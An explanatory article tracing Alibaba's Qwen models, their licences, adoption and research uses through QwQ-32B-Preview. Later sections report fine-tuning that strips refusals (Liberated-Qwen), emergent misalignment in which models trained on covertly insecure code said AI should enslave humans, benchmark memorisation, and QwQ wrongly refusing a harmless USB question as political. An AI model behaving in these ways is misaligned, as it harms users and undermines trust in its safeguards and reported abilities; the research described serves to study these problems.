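# Alibaba's Qwen open-weight models, from Qwen-7B (August 2023) to QwQ-32B-Preview (November 2024)

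## What did Alibaba release, and on what terms?

Qwen is a family of large language models that Alibaba Cloud, the cloud-computing business of the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba, began releasing to the public in August 2023. The name is short for the models' Chinese name, Tongyi Qianwen. Qianwen means roughly "thousands of prompts". Alibaba Cloud had released three more generations by September 2024. In November 2024 the same team released QwQ-32B-Preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering.

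A language model consists mainly of its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Model names usually include the number of parameters, so Qwen-72B has about 72 billion. Developers measure training text in tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. A model is open-weight if its developer publishes the weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it, inspect it or train it further. "Open-weight" is more accurate than Alibaba's usual term, "open source", because the company published weights and some code but kept its training data private. Most Qwen sizes came in two versions, a base model trained only to predict text and an instruct model (which Alibaba first called a chat model) trained further to answer requests.

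### The releases

*Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes a design adapted from LLaMA, Meta's open-weight model family. LLaMA is a version of the Transformer, the standard network for language models, and predicts each token from the tokens before it. Some of the Qwen team's changes were small trade-offs, such as using extra memory for separate weights for reading tokens in and writing them out. In a more visible change, the team added common Chinese characters and words, along with entries for other languages, to an existing vocabulary of tokens, bringing it to about 152,000 entries. Chinese text then breaks into fewer tokens, so it takes less computation to process.

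Alibaba often gets credit as the first large Chinese technology company to release the weights of such a model. That may be true, but it was not the first Chinese organisation to do so. Baichuan, a start-up, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute, had both released weights earlier in 2023, and Bai and colleagues compared Qwen with several other Chinese open models, including ChatGLM2 and InternLM.

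The table lists each release and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects from law to physics. The scores are percentages that Alibaba reported for the base models.

| Release | Date | Sizes | Training tokens | MMLU | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B, Qwen-14B | August and September 2023 | 7B, 14B | 2.4 trillion (7B), 3 trillion (14B) | 58.2 (7B), 66.3 (14B) | Tongyi Qianwen licence |
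| Qwen-72B, Qwen-1.8B | 30 November 2023 | 1.8B, 72B | 2.2 trillion (1.8B), 3 trillion (72B) | 44.6 (1.8B) | Alibaba's own terms |
| Qwen1.5 | Early 2024 | Eight sizes from 0.5B to 110B, plus one mixture-of-experts model | 3 trillion | 77.5 (72B) | Alibaba's own terms |
| Qwen2 | 7 June 2024 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 57B (mixture of experts), 72B | 7 trillion for most sizes | 84.2 (72B) | Apache 2.0, except 72B |
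| Qwen2.5 | 19 September 2024 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B | 18 trillion | 86.1 (72B) | Apache 2.0, except 3B and 72B |

The first Qwen models did well for their size but trailed the leading models. Qwen-7B scored 58.2, against 46.8 for the 7B version of Llama 2, then Meta's current family. The larger Qwen-14B still scored below the 70B Llama 2 (66.3 against 69.8), and Bai and colleagues acknowledged that it lagged behind OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A year later, Qwen2.5-72B scored 86.1, against 85.2 for Meta's Llama-3-405B, a model more than five times as large. A gap of 0.9 points on one exam is weak evidence of which model was better, but roughly matching the larger model at a fifth of its size meant significantly lower hardware costs.

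### What drove the gains

Little of this progress came from making the models larger. Over three generations, Alibaba's 72B base models improved from 77.5 to 84.2 and then 86.1 on MMLU with almost no change in parameter count. The 7B models improved even more in mathematics. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the score rose from 11.6 for the first Qwen-7B to 20.3 for Qwen1.5-7B and 44.2 for Qwen2-7B.

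The architectural changes described in *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) mostly helped the models handle long inputs and run more efficiently, and would not obviously raise exam scores. One of them, grouped-query attention, lets several parts of the attention mechanism share the intermediate results that a model must keep in memory while it generates text. Late in training, the team also increased the length of its training texts from 4,096 to 32,768 tokens. Two further techniques let the larger models handle about 131,000 tokens.

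Qwen2's 57B model is a mixture of experts. In each layer, many small sub-networks, called experts, replace one large one. A routing network selects 8 of 64 experts for each token, and another 8 process every token, so each token uses only 14 billion of the model's 57 billion parameters. To make the experts, the team copied parts of Qwen2-7B, shuffled the copies so that they differed, and reset half of each expert's parameters to random values. They then trained the model on another 4.5 trillion tokens. On most tests it roughly matched dense models (those that use every parameter on every token) with around 30 billion parameters.

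The main change between generations was the training data. Alibaba trained the first generation on up to 3 trillion tokens of web pages, books, encyclopaedias and code. Qwen2 used 7 trillion, with much more code, mathematics and text in about 30 languages, and Qwen2.5 used 18 trillion. For Qwen2, the team used earlier Qwen models to filter out low-quality text and write new training text. It used Qwen2 models to do the same for Qwen2.5.

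While developing Qwen2, the team loosened its quality threshold, which expanded the dataset from 7 trillion to 12 trillion tokens, but a model trained on the larger set did not perform significantly better. Yang and colleagues concluded that more data does not necessarily help, and they used the stricter 7-trillion-token set for every model except the 0.5B one. The later increase to 18 trillion tokens is consistent with this, because by then the team had better models for filtering and writing text and did not have to lower its standards to get more data. It is impossible to tell from the scores how much of the gain came from volume, filtering or synthetic text, since all three changed together.

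From the first generation on, the Qwen team mixed instruction data (tasks paired with good responses) into the initial training, before the official "instruct" training began. Bai and colleagues did so because earlier research had found that it improves performance on tasks given with few or no examples, which is how benchmarks test base models. They removed instruction samples that overlapped with the test sets they reported. Even so, the practice complicates comparisons with other companies' base models, because it may account for part of a Qwen base model's lead over a model trained on plain text.

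### From base model to instruct model

The first stage of turning a base model into an instruct model is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on example requests paired with good answers. Qwen2 used more than 500,000 examples and Qwen2.5 more than a million. These were too many for human annotators to write, so the team automated much of the work. For mathematics, a model generated many solutions to each problem, and the team kept those that reached the right answer through plausible reasoning. For programming, models wrote both solutions and tests, and the team automatically ran the solutions against the tests.

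The second stage trains the model on pairs of answers to the same request, one better than the other. The team collected about 150,000 such pairs for Qwen2.5. A method called direct preference optimization adjusts the model so that the better answer becomes more probable, relative to the worse one, than it was in the starting model.

In both generations a third stage worked on answers that the model produced during training. For Qwen2, the model wrote several answers to a request, and a reward model (a second network trained to predict which answers people prefer) picked the best and the worst to form a new preference pair. Everything in between went to waste. Qwen2.5 replaced this with GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, a method from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model writes eight answers to each question and each answer *i* receives a score *r*ᵢ. The method then computes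 how far that answer stands above or below its group:

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the eight scores) / standard deviation of the eight scores

Training makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and answers with a negative *A* less likely, in proportion to the size of *A*. Suppose two of the eight answers are right and score 1, while the other six score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight score the same, the model learns nothing from the question. Older reinforcement-learning methods for language models train an additional network to estimate how good an answer should be. GRPO is appealing because it uses the group's average instead and doesn't need that network.

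### How far to trust the scores

Every score given so far comes from Alibaba, whose staff chose the tests, the prompts and the rival models. In some of the results Alibaba published, Qwen models trailed their rivals. On the company's private English tests, Qwen2-72B-Instruct averaged 72.9, against 74.1 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a test of following precise instructions, Qwen2-7B-Instruct satisfied 54.7% of the requests, against 72.1% for Meta's 8B model. Alibaba also hired professional annotators to grade answers in ten languages on a scale of 1 to 5. Qwen2-72B-Instruct averaged 3.93, below GPT-4 Turbo at 3.98 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus at 4.15.

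A harder problem is contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. A model that has seen a question before may score well without being able to solve a new one like it. The Qwen2 team tried to remove such material, but a simple search for shared phrases also flags a lot of uncontaminated text. They therefore deleted a training passage only if it shared at least 13 tokens with a test item, in the same order, and those tokens made up at least 60% of the shorter of the two. This rule left many partial overlaps in place.

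Yang and colleagues ran a stricter check on the finished models to see whether the remaining overlap between test items and training data mattered. They flagged any test item that shared 13 consecutive tokens with the training data, then scored the models again on the other items. The check flagged 75% of HumanEval, a test of short programming problems, 31.7% of MATH, and 11.2% of MMLU. Without the flagged items, Qwen2-72B-Instruct's score rose from 86.0 to 87.0 on HumanEval, from 69.0 to 74.6 on MATH, and from 82.3 to 83.2 on MMLU. The scores should have fallen if memorised answers had been inflating them. The few declines on other tests were all below one point.

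Alibaba concluded that most flags were false positives. Programs often begin with the same lines, and textbooks repeat the same formulas, so a match of 13 tokens in code or algebra does not necessarily mean that the problem was in the training data. This explanation is plausible, and the check is evidence against the simplest suspicion, that Qwen2 scored well because its training data contained copied test items.

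The check cannot support a much stronger conclusion than that. With three quarters of HumanEval's 164 problems removed, each remaining problem is worth more than two points, so a one-point change means nothing. The rise on MATH is large enough to be meaningful, but it does not rule out memorisation. For the total to be 69.0 when the unflagged problems score 74.6, the flagged ones must have scored about 57. They were evidently harder, perhaps because long problems are more likely to contain a common 13-token run. Memorisation could have raised their score from, say, 50 to 57 and the check would have given the same result. A search for matching text also misses reworded or translated test questions, including any that an earlier Qwen model had reworded while writing synthetic training data. Outsiders could not repeat the check without the training data, so later studies of memorised test questions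 had to probe the finished models instead.

### The licences

Alibaba changed the terms for its Qwen models several times. Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen License Agreement* (2023), dated 3 August 2023, lets anyone use, modify and redistribute the models free of charge, provided they pass on the licence, mark the files they have changed and keep a copyright notice. Commercial use is also free, but a company whose product has more than 100 million monthly active users must ask Alibaba for a licence. If a user breaches the agreement, Alibaba may end it, and the user must then delete the models. Disputes go to the courts of Hangzhou. Users must also comply with any export controls that apply, whether Chinese, American or other.

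The tightest restriction on other AI developers was a ban on using the models, or any text they generated, to improve another large language model, unless that model was itself a Qwen or a derivative of one (a model made by altering Qwen's weights). This ruled out distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, for any competing family. Meta's Llama 2 licence, released two weeks earlier, already had a nearly identical ban and a user threshold of 700 million.

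Alibaba Cloud's *Tongyi Qianwen Research License Agreement* (2023) is stricter. It limits use to research and evaluation, requires every commercial user, whatever its size, to apply for permission, and keeps the ban on outputs. It is dated 30 November 2023, the day the 72B and 1.8B models came out, according to Qwen's release notes.

Alibaba substantially loosened its terms with Qwen2. In *Qwen2-VL*, a post about a later vision model, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) recounts that Alibaba moved every Qwen2 size except 72B to Apache 2.0 in June 2024. Apache 2.0 is a standard permissive licence that sets no user threshold, doesn't restrict use to research and has no rule about outputs. As a result, a developer could freely train a rival model on text from Qwen2-7B but not on text from Qwen2-72B, which would have been the better source of training data.

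Three months later, in September 2024, Alibaba removed most of that oddity. It released all the open Qwen2.5 models under Apache 2.0 except the 3B, which it restricted to research, and the flagship 72B. The 72B came under Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen License Agreement* (2024), which keeps the threshold of 100 million users but lets developers use the model's outputs to train competing models if they give credit. Anyone who trains an AI model with the 72B or its outputs, and then distributes that model or makes it available, must display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen" in its documentation.

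### After 2024

The terms kept loosening for a while. In April 2025 Alibaba released Qwen3, in sizes up to 235 billion parameters, with all the open models under Apache 2.0 and without the earlier exceptions for particular sizes.

The more important distinction was between models with open weights and models without. Alibaba sold closed models throughout this period, but in 2024 they offered customers little that the open ones lacked. Yang and colleagues reported private tests in which the open-weight Qwen2-72B-Instruct slightly outscored Qwen-Max, Alibaba's closed model from April 2024, in both Chinese and English. Alibaba's top-tier models later moved ahead of its open releases. According to the article *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, the company had kept the weights of its top-tier models private since late 2025.

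In August 2026 Alibaba made an exception. Qwen's model card for Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, a mixture-of-experts model with 2.4 trillion parameters, describes it as the first open release of a Max-class model. The downloadable version handles only text, while the version Alibaba hosts also accepts images. The technology news site eWeek reported that month that, under a new licence, companies that sell access to the model as a service, or sell an AI work assistant built on it, need a separate agreement once their revenue passes $50 million over twelve months. Internal use is exempt. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, another account of the release, reports that the licence also requires attribution for uses above 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. The 2023 threshold affected only giant consumer platforms, but the new one applies to much smaller firms, particularly those that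 would compete with Alibaba's own cloud by reselling its model. The 27B model released at the same time stayed on Apache 2.0.

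## Why did so many people build on Qwen, and what did they find?

When Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024, Meta, Google and the French company Mistral also offered capable open-weight models. A developer could adapt any of them by fine-tuning it on a smaller dataset. By May 2025 Qwen was the most common starting point.

### Reasons for choosing Qwen

Qwen's most practical advantage was its range of sizes. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the 0.5B model needs about 1 GB of memory, which is little enough for a phone, while the 72B model needs about 144 GB, which requires a server. Quantization, which stores each parameter less precisely, can shrink the 32B model to about 16 GB, small enough for a good laptop. Meta's Llama 3.1 had no model between 8B and 70B. In the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), the Qwen team said it brought back the 3B, 14B and 32B sizes because they were cheaper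 to run and other open families neglected them.

Alibaba also published a base model at every size, which suited researchers who wanted to study training on models that another company hadn't already instruction-tuned. The models were strong in mathematics and programming, partly because the team also trained them on the data used for two specialist models, Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-Coder. They handled about 30 languages, and most sizes had a permissive licence.

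Adopters' own accounts support some of these reasons. AI Singapore, a national research programme, built earlier versions of its SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages on Llama and Google's Gemma, then released one based on Qwen3-32B in November 2025. Computer Weekly reported that models such as Llama often perform poorly in the region's less widely used languages. Qwen3 covered 119 languages and dialects, and TechNode (2025) reported that Alibaba trained it on a further 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text for the project. Size also mattered, because the resulting model runs on a laptop with 32 GB of memory, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4 tops the SEA-HELM leaderboard* (2025). Few developers get as much help from Alibaba as AI Singapore did, so this case is weaker evidence of Qwen's appeal to everyone else.

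TechNode overstated the move by describing it as a switch away from Meta. The Singapore government agency IMDA lists Gemma, Meta's Llama and Qwen as foundations for SEA-LION, and GovInsider's *What Singapore’s SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI* adds a fourth. AI Singapore returned to Qwen for a later model, *Qwen-SEA-LION-v4.5-27B-IT*.

There is less evidence from companies. Red Hat (2026), a software firm, reproduced a social-media post in which Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, was reported as saying that Airbnb uses Qwen in production because it is faster and cheaper than OpenAI's models. That is a reason to choose an open model over a closed one, but not to choose Qwen over Llama. Willison (2025), whose view is closer to a developer's, noted the Apache 2.0 licences on Qwen's models in July 2025 and ran a 30B one on a laptop.

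### How widely people used it

In June 2024 Alibaba (2024) announced that Qwen2 had taken first place on the Open LLM Leaderboard of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. This brought Qwen2 attention, but the leaderboard ranked models by test scores, not by how much people used them. By September 2024 Alibaba reported more than 40 million downloads.

In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. By their count, Qwen's cumulative downloads passed Llama's in September 2025, at 325.4 million to 323.7 million. By March 2026, Qwen had 942.1 million and Llama had 476.0 million.

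Qwen took the lead earlier among new derivatives. Its share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Meta's peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%. Lambert and Brand date Qwen's first lead to June 2024 but attribute that month's spike mostly to spam. Llama led in the second half of 2024, and Qwen has held at least 40% since May 2025, so its lasting lead probably began in early 2025. Lambert and Brand see the release of Qwen2.5 as the turning point.

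Downloads are a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts a download whenever software requests a model's files, so an automated test that fetches a small model every night adds 365 downloads a year, while a company that installs a model once and serves a million customers adds one. The count also excludes downloads from other sites, including Alibaba's own ModelScope.

Automated downloads inflate the figures for small models most, and Qwen's lead depends on small models. By May 2026, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had 175 million downloads, while the much more capable Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct had 6.7 million. Among models above 250B parameters, DeepSeek had 47% of downloads, well ahead of Qwen. DeepSeek and Xiaomi also led on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. In January 2026, DeepSeek processed 31.1% of the text that open models handled there, and Xiaomi processed 27.2%.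 Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, which draws on the same data project as *The ATOM Report*, calls large models Qwen's weakness.

Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, tried to filter out the automated traffic. Using Hugging Face's internal logs, they counted at most one download per user per day and ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because outdated software often keeps fetching those without using them. Among all models created between August 2024 and August 2025, including image generators, those from Qwen's own account received 4.6% of downloads, and DeepSeek's received 9.6%.

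This lower figure leaves out some use of Qwen. Many people download models from groups that convert them to run on ordinary computers, and this ranking counts those downloads under the converter's name. One converted copy of Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct was among the ten most downloaded models of that year.

The largest claims date from August 2026. Bloomberg's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported that Alibaba's models had been downloaded more than 3 billion times in six months, and quoted Alibaba's figure of over 300,000 derivatives. The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* cites lower figures from Hugging Face, with 2,045 million downloads for the year so far and 151,448 derivatives.

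According to China Daily's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), the 3 billion is a cumulative total across all platforms. This is more plausible than a six-month total. Lambert and Brand's figures imply at least 400 million downloads before 2026, which brings Hugging Face's total to around 2.5 billion, and other platforms could account for the rest. Either way, Qwen was far ahead of Google, which had 418 million downloads on Hugging Face in 2026, and Meta, which had 227 million.

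The number of Qwen derivatives depends on what counts as one. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 models derived from Qwen, or over 200,000 if it included every model with a Qwen tag. Alibaba may have used a similarly loose definition. Many derivatives are only format conversions, and about half of all models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads. The steady rate of new derivatives is a better sign of routine use. According to Hugging Face's August report, quoted by Constellation Research, 180 to 210 new Qwen derivatives appeared each day through the first seven months of 2026, with or without a new Qwen release.

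### What fine-tuning added and removed

Some of the most popular Qwen derivatives came from DeepSeek, a competitor. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model like QwQ. R1 has 671 billion parameters, too many for most users to run, so DeepSeek also released six smaller distilled models. It made them by fine-tuning four Qwen2.5 models and two Llama models on about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1.

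DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that the distilled models did unusually well for their size. On AIME 2024, a math competition for strong American high-school students, the distilled Qwen 32B solved 72.6% of the problems, compared with 63.6% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Even the 1.5B version solved 28.9%, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main general-purpose model at the time.

DeepSeek also tested whether a smaller model could learn to reason without imitating a stronger one. It trained the same Qwen 32B base model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. The resulting model scored 47.0%, far below the distilled version. Imitating a stronger model's reasoning worked better and needed less computing power, which matters to developers with limited hardware. Distillation also worked on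 Llama, whose 8B version scored 50.4%, but users favoured the Qwen versions. By May 2026 the distilled Qwen 32B had 24.7 million downloads on Hugging Face, almost exactly as many as R1, while the distilled Llama 70B had 4.6 million.

Fine-tuning can also remove a model's refusals. Alibaba trained its instruct models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud. In March 2024 Abacus AI, a company in San Francisco, released Liberated-Qwen1.5-72B, a derivative without content restrictions. Abacus warned that the model would comply even with unethical requests, and advised users to add their own safeguards before offering it to the public. Other developers have published similar versions of later Qwen models.

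Refusals in an open-weight model are therefore a default that later developers can remove, and Alibaba cannot restore them in copies that people have already downloaded. The same is true of Llama and every other open-weight family. Liberated-Qwen's release did not show how much harm an unrestricted model could do, which depends on what the model knows and can do.

Abacus removed the restrictions on purpose, but Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Emergent Misalignment* that fine-tuning on a narrow task can damage a model's behaviour well beyond that task. They trained models on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. Afterwards the models sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. GPT-4o gave such answers about 20% of the time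 on eight selected questions, and never did so before the training. Of the open models tested, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct showed the effect most clearly, though more weakly than GPT-4o.

In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer-security class. The code was the same, but the malicious answers disappeared. The models had apparently learned from the deception in the original examples, not just from the flawed code.

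OpenAI does not publish GPT-4o's weights, so outside researchers who wanted to study the effect inside a model needed one with open weights. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, started from the Qwen result, which was hard to work with because the model gave misaligned answers only about 6% of the time and about a third of its answers were incoherent. Training on other narrow data, such as bad medical advice, produced misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, with 99% of answers coherent. The effect appeared in Qwen models as small as 0.5B, and also in Llama and Gemma models, so it is not peculiar to Qwen.

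### When random rewards worked

Another well-known result did depend on Qwen. After R1, many research groups tried to improve small models' reasoning by training them on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, using a program to reward each correct answer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was a popular model for this work. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested how much the rewards themselves contributed. They trained the model with several kinds of reward and measured its gain on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

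| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers matching the model's own majority vote | 27.1 |
| Incorrect answers | 24.1 |
| Random choice | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

Random rewards gave Qwen almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did, even though they contain no information about mathematics. The same rewards often produced no gain in Llama models or in OLMo, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI.

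Shao and colleagues proposed that the training strengthened a habit Qwen already had. Even before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B worked through 65% of the problems by writing Python code, which it could not run, and it was right more often when it wrote code. After training, even with spurious rewards, that share rose above 90%.

They suggested that the gain from random rewards comes from GRPO, the training method described earlier. The effects of random rewards should cancel out on average, but GRPO limits, or "clips", how far one update can change each token's probability, and the limit is proportional to that probability. If the limit is 20%, a token with a probability of 5% can rise only to 6%, while one at 85% can rise to 100%. Clipping therefore tends to favour whatever the model already does most. When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a consistent gain.

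Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offered a less flattering explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. They suspected that Qwen2.5's training data was contaminated. They tested the finished model, whereas Alibaba had checked Qwen2 by searching for matching text. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. It also answered 53.6% of the problems correctly from the partial question. It could not complete any of the questions in a set published after Qwen2.5's release.

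This is strong evidence that the model had memorised much of MATH-500. To test whether memorisation also explained the random-reward result, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in any training data. On these, correct rewards steadily improved the model, while random and incorrect rewards did not.

The arithmetic experiment is less conclusive than the completion test, because long calculations differ from competition problems in more than novelty. A habit such as writing code may help with a word problem but be of little use for a long sum. If so, random rewards would fail on long sums even if memorisation had nothing to do with the original gains. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration v.s. Exploitation*, later argued that spurious rewards can improve performance even without contamination. Both explanations could be true, because random rewards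 could strengthen both a useful habit and the recall of memorised answers, and under either one the random rewards taught the model no new mathematics.

Even without contamination, Qwen can make a training method look better than it is. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) applied the same reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on a number puzzle. Qwen improved far more. It already tended to check its work and back up after a mistake, which Llama rarely did. When the researchers trained Llama on examples of these behaviours before the reinforcement learning, it improved about as much as Qwen, even when the examples reached wrong answers.

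Many papers in 2025 reported that a new reward or training method had raised Qwen2.5-Math's score on MATH-500. Random rewards raised that score by at least 20 points, so a 20-point gain is not evidence that a method works. More convincing evidence would include a comparison with random rewards, tests on problems written after the model's release, and results from at least one other model family. DeepSeek's distillation results and emergent misalignment have both been replicated in other families. Findings from Qwen alone may be correct, but they could also reflect Qwen's training data, which outsiders cannot inspect.

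## What was QwQ-32B-Preview, and was it the first open reasoning model?

QwQ-32B-Preview was the Qwen team's first attempt at a model like o1, which OpenAI announced on 12 September 2024. Earlier language models could write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, if a user asked. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes using reinforcement learning to make those steps more useful. During training, o1 learned to break problems down, catch its own mistakes and try a different approach when one failed.

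Accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning before each answer. On the 2024 AIME, the full o1 solved 74.4% of the problems in a single attempt, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. The early version that OpenAI released to the public, o1-preview, solved 44.6%.

OpenAI published the results but not the training recipe. It also showed users only a summary of the chain of thought, citing user experience, competitive advantage and a wish to keep the raw reasoning unaltered so that it could be monitored. Other developers knew that the approach worked but had to figure out how to reproduce it themselves.

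### What Alibaba released

Alibaba released QwQ in late November 2024, eleven weeks after OpenAI announced o1. The name is short for "Qwen with Questions", and the team pronounces it like "quill" without the l's. According to Qwen's model card, *QwQ-32B-Preview*, the model has 32.5 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence. Its context window of 32,768 tokens has to hold both the question and all of the reasoning. Willison (2024) describes in *QwQ* running the model on the day of release from a 20 GB download. Unlike o1, QwQ showed its full chain of thought.

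The Qwen team built QwQ on Qwen2.5 but published no paper, training data or recipe with it. The model card describes the training only as "Pretraining & Post-training". Qwen's announcement, written mostly in a philosophical style, ends with a list of research directions:

- process reward models, which score each step of a solution instead of only the final answer
- critique by language models
- multi-step reasoning
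- reinforcement learning with feedback from a system

The announcement doesn't specify which of these, if any, went into QwQ. The Decoder's *Alibaba's QwQ model takes on OpenAI o1 with enhanced reasoning capabilities* noted that nobody could fully replicate the model from what Alibaba had released. Users soon asked for the training code and data.

### A worked example

The announcement includes QwQ's complete answer to a puzzle, which was to correct the equation 1 + 2 × 3 + 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 + 8 × 9 = 479 by adding a single pair of parentheses. QwQ first calculated that the left side equals 141 without parentheses, then tried different groupings. These are the main groupings it tried, in order.

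| Part of the equation that QwQ regrouped | New total |
|---|---|
| (1 + 2) × 3 | 143 |
| (1 + 2 × 3 + 4) × 5 | 169 |
| 2 × (3 + 4) × 5 | 185 |
| 4 × (5 + 6) × 7 | 387 |
| 6 × (7 + 8) × 9 | 837 |
| 2 × (3 + 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 + 8 × 9) | 275 (calculated three times) |
| 6 × (7 + 8 × 9) | 501 |
| 4 × (5 + 6 × 7 + 8 × 9) | 483 |
| 2 × (3 + 4 × 5 + 6) × 7 | 479 |

The last grouping is correct. The parentheses contain 3 + 20 + 6 = 29, so the total is 1 + 2 × 29 × 7 + 72 = 1 + 406 + 72 = 479. QwQ repeated the calculation before giving its answer.

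A model that committed to its first idea would have failed this puzzle. QwQ rejected twelve wrong groupings that used a single pair of parentheses. It also wrote down an attempt with four pairs, then corrected itself because the puzzle allowed only one. Its arithmetic was right throughout, so it was correcting its strategy.

QwQ's reasoning was also wasteful. It calculated the total of 275 in full three times. Four of the twelve groupings could not have changed the total, because they only enclosed terms that the equation already added together. Soon after noting the one-pair rule, QwQ broke it again. Its output also kept suggesting that the solution might involve subtraction or division, which the equation doesn't contain. There are only 36 ways to put one pair of parentheses around two or more of the nine numbers, so an orderly search would have been fairly short.

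Alibaba chose this example, which suits trial and error well because anyone can confirm a correct grouping in seconds. The method helps much less when the model cannot check its answer.

### Scores

Alibaba compared QwQ with o1-preview and with o1-mini, OpenAI's smaller and faster reasoning model. According to Indie Hackers' *Alibaba drops reasoning model to rival OpenAI's o1*, the company's chart showed QwQ ahead of o1-preview in mathematics but behind it in science and coding. QwQ was about level with o1-mini in mathematics and somewhat behind it in coding.

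The table compares the scores that Alibaba reported for QwQ, OpenAI reported for o1-preview, and DeepSeek later reported for o1-mini in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). All scores are percentages.

| Test | QwQ-32B-Preview | o1-preview | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 65.2 | 73.3 | 60.0 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 50.0 | 44.6 | 63.6 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 90.6 | 85.5 | 90.0 |
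| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | not reported | 53.8 |

These comparisons are rough. The 2024 AIME had 30 problems across its two papers, so QwQ's lead over o1-preview amounts to fewer than two problems. DeepSeek's LiveCodeBench figure for o1-mini includes problems published after QwQ came out. And Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a relative of QwQ, had apparently memorised much of MATH-500.

Outside tests gave mixed results. In *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) measured 93.0% on MATH-500, slightly above Alibaba's own figure. But on the model's Hugging Face discussion page, one user reported only 35 to 38 on LiveCodeBench problems from August to November 2024, and asked what prompt and settings Alibaba had used. Another user could not reproduce Alibaba's GPQA score.

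Alibaba's scores could still be right despite such gaps, because a reasoning model does badly if a tester's length limit cuts it off before it reaches an answer. The sample code in Qwen's model card limited output to 512 tokens, while QwQ averaged about 2,400 tokens per answer on MATH-500 in Chen and colleagues' tests. It is not known whether these users set their limits too low. The GPQA and LiveCodeBench scores are less certain than the MATH-500 score, and Alibaba could have resolved the doubt by publishing its full test settings.

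### Admitted faults

Alibaba acknowledged that QwQ could switch languages unexpectedly, reason in circles without reaching an answer, and do poorly on common-sense questions. When Willison asked in English for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle, QwQ answered in Chinese and took 227 seconds to finish.

The first version of the model card bluntly called the circular reasoning "Endless Repetition". Qwen's revision, *Update README.md*, used softer language, describing the same behaviour as a reflection of the model's "attempt at thorough analysis", but gave more detail about safety. Qwen acknowledged that QwQ had only basic safety measures, might produce harmful or biased responses, and could be vulnerable to prompts designed to get around its restrictions. It told users who wanted to put QwQ into a product to add their own safeguards.

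QwQ could also refuse harmless requests. According to Indie Hackers, one early user asked about the signal frequency of USB 3 and got an apology for being unable to discuss politics.

### Was it the first?

OpenAI's announcement quickly led others to try to imitate o1. *OpenR* (2024), released in October, was an open-source framework for building models on o1's principles. By December there were enough attempts for a survey, *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), to compare their methods. Three models released in the same few weeks as QwQ are the strongest candidates for the first open reasoning model.

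| Model | Released | Weights available | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Lite-Preview | 20 November 2024 | No | None announced |
| Marco-o1 (7B) | About a week before QwQ | Yes | Apache 2.0 |
| Skywork o1 Open (8B) | Same week as QwQ | Yes | Skywork's own licence |
| QwQ-32B-Preview (32.5B) | 27 or 28 November 2024, depending on time zone | Yes | Apache 2.0 |

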